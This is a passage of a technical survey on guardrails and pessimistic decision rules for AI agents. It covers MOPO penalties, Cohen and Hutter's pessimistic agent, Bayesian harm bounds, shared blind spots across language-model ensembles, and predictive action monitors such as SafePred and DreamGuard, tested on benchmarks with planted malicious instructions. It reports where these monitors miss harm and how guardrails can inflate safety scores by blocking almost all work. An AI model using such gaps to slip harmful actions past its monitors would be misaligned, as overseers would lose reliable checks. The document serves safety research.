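Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply the same idea to a learned model of how the world responds to actions. For a situation $s$ and an action $a$, the policy trains on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

The function $u$ is an "admissible error estimator" if, for every situation and action, it is at least as large as the distance between the model's forecast and the real distribution of what comes next. The factor $\lambda$ converts this distance into units of reward. If rewards are bounded by $r_{\max}$ and the policy discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$, then $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\lambda$ is $99\,r_{\max}$, because a small mistake about the next step can affect everything after it. Under these conditions, the policy's penalized return in the model is a lower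 bound on its real return.

Nobody can calculate the distance, because it depends on the real world's behaviour, which is unknown. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point and proposes a substitute. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any model in their ensemble predicts for the next state, and acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". They also leave $\lambda$ for the user to tune, since the theoretical value applies only to a true error bound. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such methods typically use ensemble disagreement.

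The substitute often works well. In one test, Yu and colleagues had records of a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead and wanted a policy that would make it run at a 30-degree angle. Their method earned an average return of 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best run in the records and 14 for the unpenalized method it builds on. But on one standard dataset from a hopping robot, it scored 24, compared with 56 for the unpenalized method and 112 for imitating the records. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise reports that well-calibrated uncertainty and a well-chosen $\lambda$ should in theory allow only safe improvements, but that in practice the method often fails to match expert decisions in its own data.

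Researchers can test such a penalty when they know the true outcomes. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained models on records from one policy and measured how well several penalties correlated with the models' actual errors on records from other policies. A high correlation means that the penalty usually rises with the error, but a single action could still have a ruinous error and almost no penalty. The proof requires the penalty to be large enough on every action.

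*Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, a penalty from an ensemble of Bayesian neural networks meets Jin and colleagues' condition.

A large enough penalty needs no estimate of the error. According to *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a provably correct version of MOPO would need to penalize every action missing from the records by about the highest possible total reward. No error can be larger than the whole range of rewards, so this penalty covers shared errors too, but it leaves the policy almost no reason to try anything new. It also protects only against actions missing from the records, and a routine action like deleting old backups is probably in them.

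### Preparing for the worst plausible hypothesis

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each a prior weight. As data arrive, it multiplies each weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the data, then rescales the weights to add up to one. These new weights are called posterior weights. A cautious learner can prepare for the worst hypothesis that still has a reasonable weight.

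Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized pessimistic agent. At each step, it collects the most probable hypotheses until they cover a share $\beta$ of the posterior, such as 95 per cent. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those hypotheses. It can also hand the decision to a mentor, such as a human, and does so more often when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less.

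Their safety theorem covers an event $E$ that has never happened, such as some kind of catastrophe. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of one particular hypothesis, $\mu_E$. It matches the real world exactly until $E$ happens, and from then on the reward is zero forever. Before $E$ happens, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one, so no data can favour the truth over it. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ probably always stays in the set that the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The designer does not have to define $E$ or know that it is possible.

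The bound can require extreme caution. If $\mu_E$ has a prior weight of one in a million and the designer wants 99 per cent safety, $\beta$ must be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter argue that the weight of the truth can be much larger in practice if the mentor acts first for a while and the agent starts with what it learned during that time.

The theorem assumes that the true world is among the hypotheses, and its proof needs $\mu_E$ to be among them too. Cohen and Hutter meet the second requirement by including every world-model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory. They consider the first assumption harmless if the set is large enough, such as one containing every world-model that a program can approximate in a certain technical sense. But nobody can carry out the calculation with a set that large. They say the agent is tractable only for very simple sets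 of hypotheses, and hope approximations will preserve the results.

Ni and colleagues describe the usual practice as using a finite ensemble in place of the posterior, with equal weight on each of its $N$ members. This is a drastic approximation because every other hypothesis gets zero weight, and since Bayes' rule multiplies weights, no amount of data can raise it. Taking the lowest score among five predictors resembles Cohen and Hutter's rule, but if all five omit the lost records from their predictions, the set lacks the hypothesis that makes the rule safe.

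Kato and colleagues doubt that any practical set of models contains the truth, because models simplify reality. A larger set can come closer, but the best model in it is harder to find. Cohen and Hutter's very large set requires so much computation because of the same trade-off.

In the hospital case, the guarantee is limited even for the ideal agent, because the theorem applies only to events that a program can identify from the agent's past observations and actions. "Deleting an old backup" qualifies, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to do it. Once the mentor has deleted one, the event has a precedent and the theorem no longer covers it. "Deleting the only copy" does not qualify if nothing the agent has seen distinguishes an only copy from a spare. The theorem can still cover narrower events, such as deleting a backup from this server, but a prior that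 favours simple hypotheses would give those events less weight, which would weaken the bound.

### An upper bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to a guardrail, a check that rejects an action if its probability of harm is too high. They illustrate it with a committee whose members hold different theories, all consistent with the evidence. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct one. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the guardrail uses the highest estimate from the theories with enough posterior weight.

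If the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, they prove that this approach eventually gives a valid upper bound, but not how many observations it takes. Their other result allows the source to change over time, as it does when an agent's own actions affect what it sees. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. Call this set $I^\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action $x$,

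$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds depend on the true theory having a prior weight above zero. If that weight is zero, no positive $\alpha$ is small enough for the bounds to hold. For independent data, they say the posterior then concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. Closeness is averaged over all observations, so the closest theory can still assign far too low a probability to a rare disaster. They suggest a possible way around the assumption, which is to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. They list this as an open problem, along with the errors of a learned estimator, which an agent might exploit.

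They tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded if a reward was too high. The machine had 1,024 possible settings, each with equal prior weight, so the true one was always among the theories considered. For a 95 per cent guarantee, $\alpha$ would have to be below about 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent received little reward. When $\alpha$ was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm of actions with a true 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that simply averages over the theories. An $\alpha$ low enough for the guarantee can therefore stop the agent from doing much, even when the true theory is among those considered.

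### An allowance for a flawed model

If the truth may be missing from the hypotheses, a designer can reserve some probability for that possibility. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. Let $q$ be the chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed, $p_{\text{sound}}$ the risk of disaster if the argument is sound, and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ the risk if it is not. The overall risk is then

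$$p = p_{\text{sound}}\,(1-q) + p_{\text{flawed}}\,q$$

Suppose that the predictors put the risk of an action at 0.01 per cent. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent chance that they omit something important, and that the risk in that case is 5 per cent. The total is

$$0.0001 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.000098 + 0.001 \approx 0.0011$$

or about 0.11 per cent, eleven times the prediction. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the predicted risk were 10 per cent, the same allowance would barely matter, and the total would be 9.9 per cent. The correction is therefore most important where every predictor is confident that an action is safe. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same argument about courts that have to assess dangerous experiments, and cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. The chance of a mistake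 in the reasoning is far higher than that.

Ord and colleagues give examples of experts leaving something out. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a fisherman. A particle collider in the United States had run for five years before two researchers noticed a significant gap in its safety argument.

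Adding a second argument reduces the allowance if the two fail independently. If five predictors each had a 2 per cent chance of omitting the disaster, all five would omit it about three times in a billion if their omissions were independent, but 2 per cent of the time if they always omitted it together. An ensemble therefore justifies a smaller allowance only if there is evidence that its members omit different things.

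### When the allowance changes a choice

An allowance that lowers the value of every action by the same amount can correct the estimated risk, but the actions keep the same ranking, so the policy makes the same choice. To affect the choice, the allowance has to vary with something observable, such as how new, large or irreversible an action is, or the policy has to have an option of doing nothing that is exempt from the allowance.

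In the hospital, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the predictors' lists omit something and, if they do, a 5 per cent chance of a disaster with a loss of 12,000 units. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.05 × 12,000 = 12 units. If the worst hidden consequence of a reversible action is a loss of only 1,000 units, the same probabilities give it an allowance of 1 unit.

| Allowance | Delete | Move | Do nothing | Choice |
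|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 0 | Delete |
| 12 for every option | −2 | −7 | −12 | Delete |
| 12 for both actions, none for doing nothing | −2 | −7 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 12 if irreversible, 1 if reversible, none for doing nothing | −2 | 4 | 0 | Move |
| True value | −10 | 5 | 0 | Move |

Only the allowance that depends on reversibility leads to the best choice. It works even if no one thinks of patient records, because the command is enough to tell that only one of the actions destroys data. If the designer used the predictors to judge whether the deletion was reversible, they might all wrongly predict that copies exist, and the blind spot would return. The count-based penalty of Jin and colleagues is likewise an allowance that varies with novelty.

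In a task with many steps, a fixed penalty for each action favours plans with fewer actions. Those plans aren't necessarily safer, since one deletion can do more harm than a hundred file transfers.

### Are such allowances arbitrary or paralysing?

One objection is that the allowance could forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that a trivial action leads to disaster. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two allowances cancel out. This reply also counts against automatically exempting inaction. If the hospital's servers are nearly full, doing nothing could cause a crash, so it needs its own allowance. Paralysis is still a practical risk, as the test with the exploding machine showed. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did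 more harm than good, and their own agent avoids paralysis only because it can ask a mentor.

The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. In the worked example, lowering the risk in the flawed case from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent reduces the total to about 0.02 per cent, and raising it to 50 per cent increases the total to about 1 per cent. Ord and colleagues concede that both parts of the second term are very hard to estimate, especially the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. They answer that rough numbers are enough to show when a tiny predicted risk is not credible. Leaving the term out sets it to zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly too low.

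They also apply the argument to their own work. In their example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion, and their method raises it to about one in a million. Someone who is 90 per cent sure the method is wrong should still put the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

Past errors can make the numbers less arbitrary. Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough lower limit on how often arguments contain serious flaws. One statistical model puts the retraction rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 under close scrutiny. A designer could similarly test consequence predictors on past actions whose results they have not seen, and count how often every predictor leaves out a severe outcome that occurred.

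## How often do different language models make the same mistake?

The size of the allowance an ensemble needs depends on how often all its members fail at once. Most measurements of this come from exam questions with known answers. A few come from forecasts and rough estimates, which are closer to predicting an action's consequences.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same questions to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from leading systems of mid-2026, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to small open models. The study excluded versions built to reason at length before answering. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, 330 problems had an answer from every model. All 67 models got 17 of these wrong, an all-wrong rate of 5.2 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent interval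 is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

Every model is wrong on 5.2 per cent of these problems, so any rule that picks one of the models' own answers, such as a majority vote, cannot score above 94.8 per cent. Averaging numerical answers can do better, but only if the errors partly cancel.

Chen repeated the test on other kinds of question:

| Questions | Models | All wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
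| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition maths | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

The last two rows use questions from the same science test, with and without the answer options. Guessing probably explains part of the gap. When 52 models choose among four options, at least one is likely to pick the right one even if none knows the answer, so the multiple-choice figure leaves out some joint failures. The free-response figure also depends on how the answers were marked. A panel of five language models marked them by majority vote. If one judge's approval is enough, the rate falls to 3.8 per cent, and if all five must approve, it rises to 24.1 per cent.

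A consequence predictor has to identify the lost patient records as a possible outcome without a list of options, so the free-response results are more relevant, although none of these questions is about harm.

### What pairwise correlations leave out

Researchers often describe shared failure by the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over all pairs. Chen proves that with three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine the all-wrong rate. The proof uses an example that fits on four equally likely questions and three models, A, B and C:

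| Question | Models that are wrong, case 1 | Models that are wrong, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, each model gets half the questions wrong, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them. Independent errors would give the same figures, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the all-wrong rate is zero in case 1 and 25 per cent in case 2.

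Predicting the all-wrong rate from pairwise correlations requires an assumption about how the models behave as a group. Chen used a Gaussian copula, which gives each model a hidden score on every question, drawn from correlated bell curves, and counts the model as wrong if the score falls below a threshold. With one average correlation for all pairs, it predicted that every model would fail 2.1 per cent of the MATH-500 problems. With a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs, it predicted 2.3 per cent. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the first prediction (90 per cent interval 1.7 to 3.4). Another copula, which makes joint failures more likely, still predicted only 2.6 per cent.

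An earlier version of the analysis put the gap at 32 times because it used the wrong correlation in the copula: the one between the models' right-or-wrong marks instead of the one between the hidden scores. Chen reports this mistake and warns that others make it too.

The remaining gap would make sense if some questions defeat every model for a common reason. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of questions are like this, and that on the rest each of $m$ models errs independently with probability $\alpha$. The all-wrong rate is then

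$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha^m$$

With $\pi$ at 5 per cent and $\alpha$ at 30 per cent, two models are both wrong about 14 per cent of the time, five models are all wrong 5.2 per cent of the time, and 67 models are all wrong 5.0 per cent of the time. Adding models makes it less likely that they all fail by chance, but it doesn't remove the failures they share, so the rate never falls below 5 per cent. A Gaussian copula fitted to the pairs has no such lower limit, and the rate it predicts keeps falling towards zero as the group grows. In Chen's data, the ratio of observed to predicted failures rose from 1.0 for groups of two models to 2.5 for all 67.

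Low pairwise correlations are weak evidence that an ensemble has few shared blind spots. Counting joint failures is more reliable but takes many cases. By the rule of three, a designer needs about 3,000 cases with no joint failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

### Could wrong answer keys explain the result?

If the answer key is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), which found label errors in fifteen benchmarks, gives an example from a set of school arithmetic problems. Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and then buys 3 more there. The question asks how many he brought, and the key lists 9 instead of 6.

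According to *ASyMOB* (2025), up to 5 to 10 per cent of the items in existing mathematical benchmarks have labelling or formatting errors, so wrong answer keys could account for the share of MATH-500 problems that every model got wrong. Difficult benchmarks can have more errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, revised or removed 42 per cent of the 350 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark after a review. In the Leipzig benchmark, authors corrected four answers during the evaluation rounds, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

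Marking programs also reject some correct answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that its own program for marking mathematics problems does not recognise every equivalent form of an answer. Chen re-marked all the answers after finding that an earlier program penalised wordy models, but does not report auditing the MATH-500 answer key. The best model's score of only 83.6 per cent is another reason to suspect marking errors, because Chen elsewhere lists MATH-500 among the benchmarks that leave leading models little room to improve.

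Questions that models fail are also more likely to have wrong answer keys. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), human checkers judged about 41 per cent of the labels wrong in a set of images chosen because models fail on them. If the same share applied to Chen's 17 problems, about seven would have wrong keys and ten would remain, for an all-wrong rate of about 3 per cent. That is close to the copula's prediction, but removing the wrong keys would lower the prediction too, because they also make each pair of models look more alike. This is only a rough guide to how much of the gap could disappear, because the 41 per cent figure comes from images rather than maths problems.

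The programming test provides stronger evidence. Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the marking program, and allowed three times the official time limit so that slower but correct programs would not fail. All 18 models still failed 5 of the 63 problems. This is good evidence that strong models sometimes fail together on open-ended tasks, although the 5.2 per cent figure may be too high.

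### Do the wrong answers match?

A question that every model gets wrong is not always a shared blind spot. The models may give many different wrong answers, and a penalty can detect that disagreement. Chen's rate counts these questions along with those where the wrong answers match, so it may overstate how often an ensemble is confidently wrong.

Several studies have used multiple-choice tests to measure how often models make the same mistake. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. All 15 models failed the other five questions, but these failures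 are weak evidence of shared ignorance of the law. One question referred to a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, one concerned a contested doctrine, and two had "both" or "none" as the right answer.

Larger tests of older models found less overlap, but still more than expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

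In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer to each of these questions was spread about evenly from 23 per cent, roughly what chance would give, to 100 per cent. The models therefore disagreed widely on some of the questions they all failed and agreed completely on others. If every predictor leaves out a disaster, they likewise all agree on the same mistake.

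### How many independent predictors is an ensemble worth?

For numerical predictions, one figure can express how much the members of an ensemble overlap. Suppose that $N$ predictors have errors with the same variance and that every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The effective number of independent predictors is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of predictors is the number of independent predictors whose average would have the same error variance as the average of these $N$. It equals $N$ with no correlation and 1 with perfect correlation, and it approaches $1/\rho$ as $N$ grows. Here $\rho$ is the fraction of each predictor's error variance that comes from the shared part $c$ rather than the individual part $u$. In the earlier ensemble, the shared part contributed 9 of the 10 units of variance, so $\rho$ is 0.9 and the five predictors are equivalent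 to 1.09 independent ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, estimated $\rho$ with Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 problems and measured the errors in powers of ten. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 such answers are worth 1.10 independent ones. For answers from different models the correlation was 0.59, so 30 of those are worth 1.65. Adding more answers with the same correlation could not raise that above 1.7.

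Averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent. If the errors on each problem had been as likely to be too high as too low, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent. The random variation in the answers averaged out, but it was small compared with the error that a model repeated every time it answered the same problem.

All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion. This pattern explains only about a sixth of the repeated error, but it could matter for safety. If models estimate damages in the same way, an ensemble would understate the largest losses, and all its members would err in the same direction.

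Disagreement in this study often changed without a similar change in error. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers, the spread within a team grew from 0.10 to 0.44 powers of ten, but the team's error changed by about 1 per cent at most. When five copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread fell by 93 per cent, but the error they repeated on each problem barely changed. An uncertainty penalty would have grown in the first case and nearly vanished in the second, though the predictions were about as good as before.

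Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the answer key. They flagged 29 problems on which the models agreed closely with one another but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. Four of these could be checked independently, and the models were right each time. Removing all 29 lowered the models' average shared error by only 5 per cent. This is a demanding check because some of the 29 may be real shared errors, since a shared blind spot also produces close agreement far from the truth. However, the study did not test leading models. The models it used were small, with at most 73 billion parameters, and ran with extended reasoning switched off.

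Forecasting real events is even closer to predicting consequences. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding the 27 per cent of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, though Spiro gives 1.3.

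That correlation overstates how similar the models' forecasts are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so two models' errors on the same event both include the same outcome. Suppose that half the events happen, and two forecasters independently pick their probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome's variance is 0.25 and each forecast's is 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 could therefore arise without any shared misconception.

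All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of shared error. Chance in the outcomes doesn't explain all of their error, since the Metaculus community's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. However, the community had the advantage of following the news while the questions were open.

Zerhoudi's survey predictions fall in the same range. All six models shared 58 per cent of the error variance, and averaging them removed the other 42 per cent, so the six together were equivalent to about 1.7 independent predictors.

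These figures are averages over all questions, so they may not reflect the cases that matter most. An ensemble can have a high effective number on routine questions even if all its members fail to predict the same rare disaster.

### Do more capable models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer. On the test with four options, a one standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in their agreement on errors. Models from the same company also tended to make the same errors, but the pattern remained after they controlled for this.

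Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on at least 81 per cent of questions simply by being right. The measure is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

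Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is that probability for two independent models with the same accuracies as these two. A value of zero means the models agree no more often than their accuracies imply. The analysis covered more than 130 models, according to The Decoder's news report *language models tend to favor other llms*.

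Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A model that checks a forecast may therefore approve mistakes it would have made.

Errors in the answer keys could produce part of this trend. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of the questions they "fail" are ones where the key is wrong. When two good models both answer such a question correctly, they are marked as making the same mistake. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that roughly a third to a half of the five most accurate models' errors were on images with doubtful labels.

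Even if the trend is real, better models can fail together less often, because the all-wrong rate cannot exceed the best model's error rate. Suppose each model's error rate falls from 20 to 5 per cent, while the share of its errors that the whole group makes rises from a quarter to four fifths. The all-wrong rate then falls from 5 to 4 per cent. But when a given model is wrong, at least one other model is right only a fifth of the time, down from three quarters. The ensemble is safer overall, but agreement among its models is less useful for judging whether a particular forecast is right.

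### Ranking actions and measuring their risk

In Zerhoudi's survey study, disagreement between models was a good sign of error for differences between two countries, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.87, and a weaker sign for single countries, with an AUC of 0.71. Chance is 0.5. The result for differences held on a separate set of questions (0.86) and with only one model from each family (0.88).

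Comparing different models also helped more than asking one model repeatedly. For five of the six models, the variation in a model's own answers predicted its bad differences with an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.58. Disagreement between the models scored 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates. If people can check only a few estimates, a designer can use disagreement between models to decide which to check first.

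Taking differences between countries did not remove the shared error that varied from country to country, which made up 21 per cent of the original error variance. The average error fell only from 0.199 for single countries to 0.166 for differences.

Disagreement also became less informative when estimates were selected using the models' own predictions. Zerhoudi repeated the analysis using only the answer the models predicted would be most popular for each question. The AUC fell to 0.61 for differences and 0.35 for single countries. At 0.35, bad estimates tended to show less disagreement than good ones. Zerhoudi warns that the selection itself may have contributed to this. A policy in training makes a similar selection because it favours actions the predictors score highly.

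An ensemble can therefore be better at ranking similar actions than at measuring how risky each one is. Suppose the hospital's agent can delete either of two sets of backups. The predictors score these actions at 10 and 8, but they all overlook an expected loss of 20 from either deletion. The true values are −10 and −12, so the ranking is correct, but both actions are worse than doing nothing, which is worth 0. A rule that blocks actions above a fixed level of risk would fail here too, because the predicted risk omits this loss and the limit does not correct for it.

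## Do language models overlook severe consequences?

In tests of guardrails, which check an agent's actions before they take effect, models asked to foresee harm often miss it. These tests are better evidence about disasters than how often all models get an exam question wrong, because a wrong exam answer harms nobody. But no published study appears to have measured how often every member of an ensemble leaves out the same severe consequence, so anyone who wants that rate has to infer it from other results.

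### Guardrails that look ahead

Most guardrails judge whether an action looks dangerous now. *SafePred* is meant to catch actions that look harmless but do damage later. For example, an agent setting up a software project may change the computer's version of Python. The project then runs, but other programs that need the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the whole system.

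The guardrail first uses a language model to turn written safety documents into a list of rules. Before each action, a model receives the screen's contents, the task, the plan, the last few steps and the proposed action. It describes what the action will change immediately and how it could affect the task later, then names any rules those outcomes would break. A fixed formula converts the broken rules into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives the explanation and has to revise its action and plan. The designers avoid simulating the future step by step because they consider long simulations unreliable.

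With the guardrail, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules rose from 87 to 99 per cent on OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, and from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent on WASP, which plants malicious instructions on websites. The evidence about delayed harm is thinner. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, compliance rose from 93.2 to 100 per cent, which is consistent with only three violations in 44 tasks without the guardrail. A general safety prompt also achieved 100 per cent, but the agent then completed almost none of the tasks. A language model judged compliance, so a harm that both the guardrail and the judge missed would count as compliance.

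*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller network that never writes out a forecast. The network keeps a running numerical summary of what the agent has done and predicts how the proposed action will change it. From this prediction it calculates two scores. One estimates whether the action would do immediate harm. The other is trained to rise over the steps that lead up to a harmful action, so the guardrail can react to a series of steps that each look routine, such as finding an internal file, moving it to a workspace folder and creating a public link. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe runs, to keep false alarms near a chosen rate. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

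On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which danger builds over several steps, this guardrail intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3 per cent of unsafe runs. However, the network had trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and the test probably included only 27 unsafe runs, judging by the percentages. On three benchmarks that were new to it, the guardrail flagged 74 to 77 per cent of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 10 to 29 per cent of safe ones.

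Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred on all four benchmarks, and it flagged only 15 to 38 per cent of unsafe runs. They were testing a competitor, and they counted warnings about recorded runs, whereas SafePred's designers measured how an agent behaved after receiving its advice. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a guardrail's results on one benchmark will carry over to another.

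### What a better safety score proves

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tests a guardrail like SafePred with four newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.7-Flash. In digital office tasks, blocking actions predicted to have bad consequences raised all four models' scores for following the rules by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but three of the four completed less of their work. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe rose for only one model. The guardrail also made the agents process three to six times as much text.

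The researchers then reversed the forecasts, so that the guardrail blocked what the predictor considered safe and allowed what it considered dangerous. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, the safety score in the office tasks rose further, from 85.1 to 90.1, while the task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that can barely act has few chances to break a rule, so a guardrail can improve a safety score without accurate forecasts. Measuring a predictor's accuracy therefore requires scoring its forecasts directly.

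### How accuracy hides missed harms

The same researchers did this with recorded runs from the office and household tasks. They tested seven prediction models, five in each setting. They gave each model the run so far, a proposed action and some safety rules. The model then had to predict whether a particular action in the run was risky and which rules it broke. At the first horizon, this was the proposed action. At the furthest, it was the sixth action in the office tasks and the third in the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

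Two measures matter here. Accuracy is the share of all actions that the predictor labels correctly, and recall is the share of risky actions that it flags. When harm is rare, they can point in opposite directions. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 actions are risky:

| Predictor | Risky actions flagged | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 0% |
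| Warns rarely | 5 of 20 | 5 | 98.0% | 25% |
| Warns often | 18 of 20 | 60 | 93.8% | 90% |

The predictor that frequently warns has the lowest accuracy, but it is the only one that catches most of the dangerous actions. Five predictors that never warn would each be 98 per cent accurate and agree on all 1,000 actions.

In the recorded runs, models often had fairly high accuracy but weak recall. Some less accurate models had steadier recall than more accurate ones. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first horizon while accuracy stayed about the same. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the pattern is clearer than its size. The pattern also has exceptions. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly stable recall when it predicted the later action directly, and some of the household results improved again at later horizons.

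Some misses at later horizons are wrong guesses about what the agent will do next rather than overlooked consequences. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads an internal report, drafts a summary and then publishes a version that contains personal identifiers. The first step alone doesn't show that the agent will leave the identifiers in. At the first horizon, the predictor is given the action it has to judge, so a wrong guess about the agent's next step can't explain a miss.

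Two of the recorded cases show different ways to miss a harm. In one, an agent was about to file a compliance report. The predictor looked for private data such as social security numbers, found none and rated the risk as zero. The agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of a rule about access to adjacent cases. The forecast had not mentioned this breach.

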